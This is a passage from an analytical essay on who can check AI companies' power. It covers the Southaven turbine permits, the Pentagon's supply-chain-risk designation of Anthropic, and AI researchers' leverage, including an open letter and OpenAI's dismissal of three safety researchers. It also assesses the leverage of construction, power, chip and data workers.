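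On 9 and 10 November the state's permit board heard objections to a permanent gas plant in Southaven and upheld the plant's permit for 41 turbines, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* says the regulator had "ruled in favor of itself". The residents and their lawyers have obtained a removal date and a useful precedent, but Colossus 2 has kept operating throughout, and its owner will be able to burn gas there for years with a permit.

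Mississippi's officials behaved as Lindblom would have predicted for a state that wants investment, but they may instead have honestly misread a rule about trailers. The court's ruling does not establish which explanation is correct. The Justice Department's intervention is harder to explain as a misreading.

Ignorance of physical production is no explanation for xAI's conduct, given how much Musk knows about gas turbines.

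### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows a government using its power against a developer. Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 27 February 2026 (the date given in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*), President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they were designating the company a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems, including systems that other contractors provide.

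Two courts have reached opposite results on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026), and in mid-November the ruling still stood. Because the designations rest on different laws, the government can lose one case and still exclude the company under the other law.

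A frontier developer with a leading model could not get the government to accept two conditions, partly because the government had other suppliers. According to an essay in The New Republic, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and many users deleted ChatGPT in protest. Competition among developers protects customers from high prices, but it also makes it easier for a government to punish a developer that refuses. ASML or TSMC would be in a much stronger position because nobody could replace them.

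The Pentagon can reasonably argue that voters elect the president and Congress, not Amodei, to decide how the army fights. Few people would want a company to be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a war because it disapproved. But the government could have bought from someone else without labelling Anthropic a danger to the country, a label more often applied to foreign suppliers.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply well beyond this case. Every developer can influence its own models, since that is how it corrects faults and blocks misuse. If this influence is itself a security risk, officials could use the same argument against any developer that attaches conditions to its products. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a head of state could replace reluctant soldiers with obedient AI. A supplier's refusal to allow certain uses is one of the few obstacles to that.

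The designation therefore limited Anthropic's power by increasing the government's. Anthropic lost military business, and other developers saw what they might lose by refusing. Its commercial position did not weaken much, judging by its stock-market filing in October and its record-breaking model in November. The designation did not address prices, access to chips or working conditions.

### Employees who are hard to replace

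AI researchers have more leverage than most employees because few people can do their work. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's early 2025 essay for Brookings, quotes an AI specialist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but companies were already paying standout researchers $5 million a year or more. The essay argues that these researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history and are more willing than their bosses to act on ethical concerns.

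The best evidence that employees can check AI executives is the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, but the staff were trying to reinstate Altman as chief executive, which they did, not to restrain him. Employees who own shares in a company may support its founder as easily as oppose him. The Brookings essay concedes that executives control the budgets for training runs, that a single employee probably cannot stop a release, and that companies replace those who resign.

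On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Within two months Amodei had called for a slowdown and the heads of the other big American developers had endorsed one. The letter may have made it easier for them to do so, since a chief executive who proposes to slow down has to worry about losing ambitious staff. Equally, the executives may already have held that view. The signatories addressed the government and did not threaten to stop work, so the letter is weak evidence of what would happen if their employers ignored them.

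Individual employees are in a much weaker position. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

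The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

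Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers disclosed and what the policies said. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee who passes on too much could do real damage. But a company that wanted to silence its critics would probably give the same explanation. Either way, OpenAI could carry on after dismissing three specialists, whereas three years earlier it could not have survived losing almost all its staff.

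Organising would let employees act together more often. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, interviewed 44 people who had organised American technology workers at 28 workplaces, and found several obstacles. American unions normally have to win recognition one company at a time, which is difficult when subcontractors employ much of the workforce. Employers have dismissed organisers. Many engineers hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job may mean leaving the country. Sum and colleagues also blame the Californian ideology, which encourages engineers to regard success as a personal achievement. They interviewed only people who had organised, most of them full-time employees, so the study can't show how common that attitude is among those who never tried.

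Employees' leverage will also shrink if AI can do their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that, of the research tasks its agents were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, enough to hire another well-paid engineer.

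Agents that succeed at 46 per cent of tasks lasting a few hours would rarely finish a long project without help. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before, and the agents succeeded at each independently, their chance of finishing it alone would be 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. At 90 per cent per task, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Researchers are therefore still essential, and while agents make each of them more productive, the best may become even more valuable. But their position could change quickly, because a moderate improvement on single tasks greatly increases the chance of finishing a long project.

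OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A developer that achieved this could wait out a strike that would have ruined it in 2023. Even now, if agents can monitor most training runs, a company whose staff walked out might keep its current models and experiments running for a while with a few loyal managers, much as oil companies needed fewer people than coal companies to keep fuel moving. The New Republic's essay argues more broadly that AI eliminates white-collar jobs before the people who hold them see themselves as workers with common interests. That may prove right for many professions, but 1,100 signatures on one letter suggest that AI researchers already see theirs.

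### Builders, power workers, chip makers and data workers

None of the other groups of workers in the AI supply chain appears to have halted a frontier training run or stopped a large data centre from opening, but some have changed the terms on which companies build and produce.

Construction workers have gained the most from their scarcity, which won them union terms in Saline Township. But their unions want data centres built because their members depend on the work, which put them at odds with the local officials who voted against the project there. Builders also lose their leverage once a data centre is running, because they can no longer delay its opening and the owner needs only a small maintenance staff.

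Power workers could stop AI services within seconds, but they have strong reasons not to. They usually supply homes and hospitals as well as data centres, so a strike would turn the public against them long before it hurt a developer. Workers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates power for Memphis, are federal employees, so the law forbids them to strike. Grid workers have even less leverage over a company with its own turbines beside a data centre. xAI has turbines in Southaven, though it put them there to get electricity sooner.

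Chip workers have gained most at companies that AI has made very profitable. In September 2025, after its unions had threatened to strike, SK Hynix agreed to put 10 per cent of its operating profit into staff bonuses. Thousands of Samsung workers went on strike in July 2024 but returned within about a month without a deal. Samsung said production was unaffected, partly because its plants are so automated. Bonuses give workers a share of the profits from AI but no say in who gets the chips. A strike by TSMC's process engineers could do much more damage than one at SK Hynix or Samsung, because TSMC's customers have no other supplier. But the engineers have no tradition of striking, and they would be under great pressure not to strike because of the consequences for Taiwan's economy.

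Data workers have the least leverage because clients can replace them so easily, even though developers need what they produce. Meta took its work away from Sama without having to stop any service. Workers on Mechanical Turk review the people who post tasks on Turkopticon, a website that Irani helped to run. The reviews help them avoid bad employers but can't make anyone raise pay. Kenya's moderators, like the residents around Colossus 2, went to court because they had no other way to make the company stop. The moderators are still waiting for a judgment on the harm itself.
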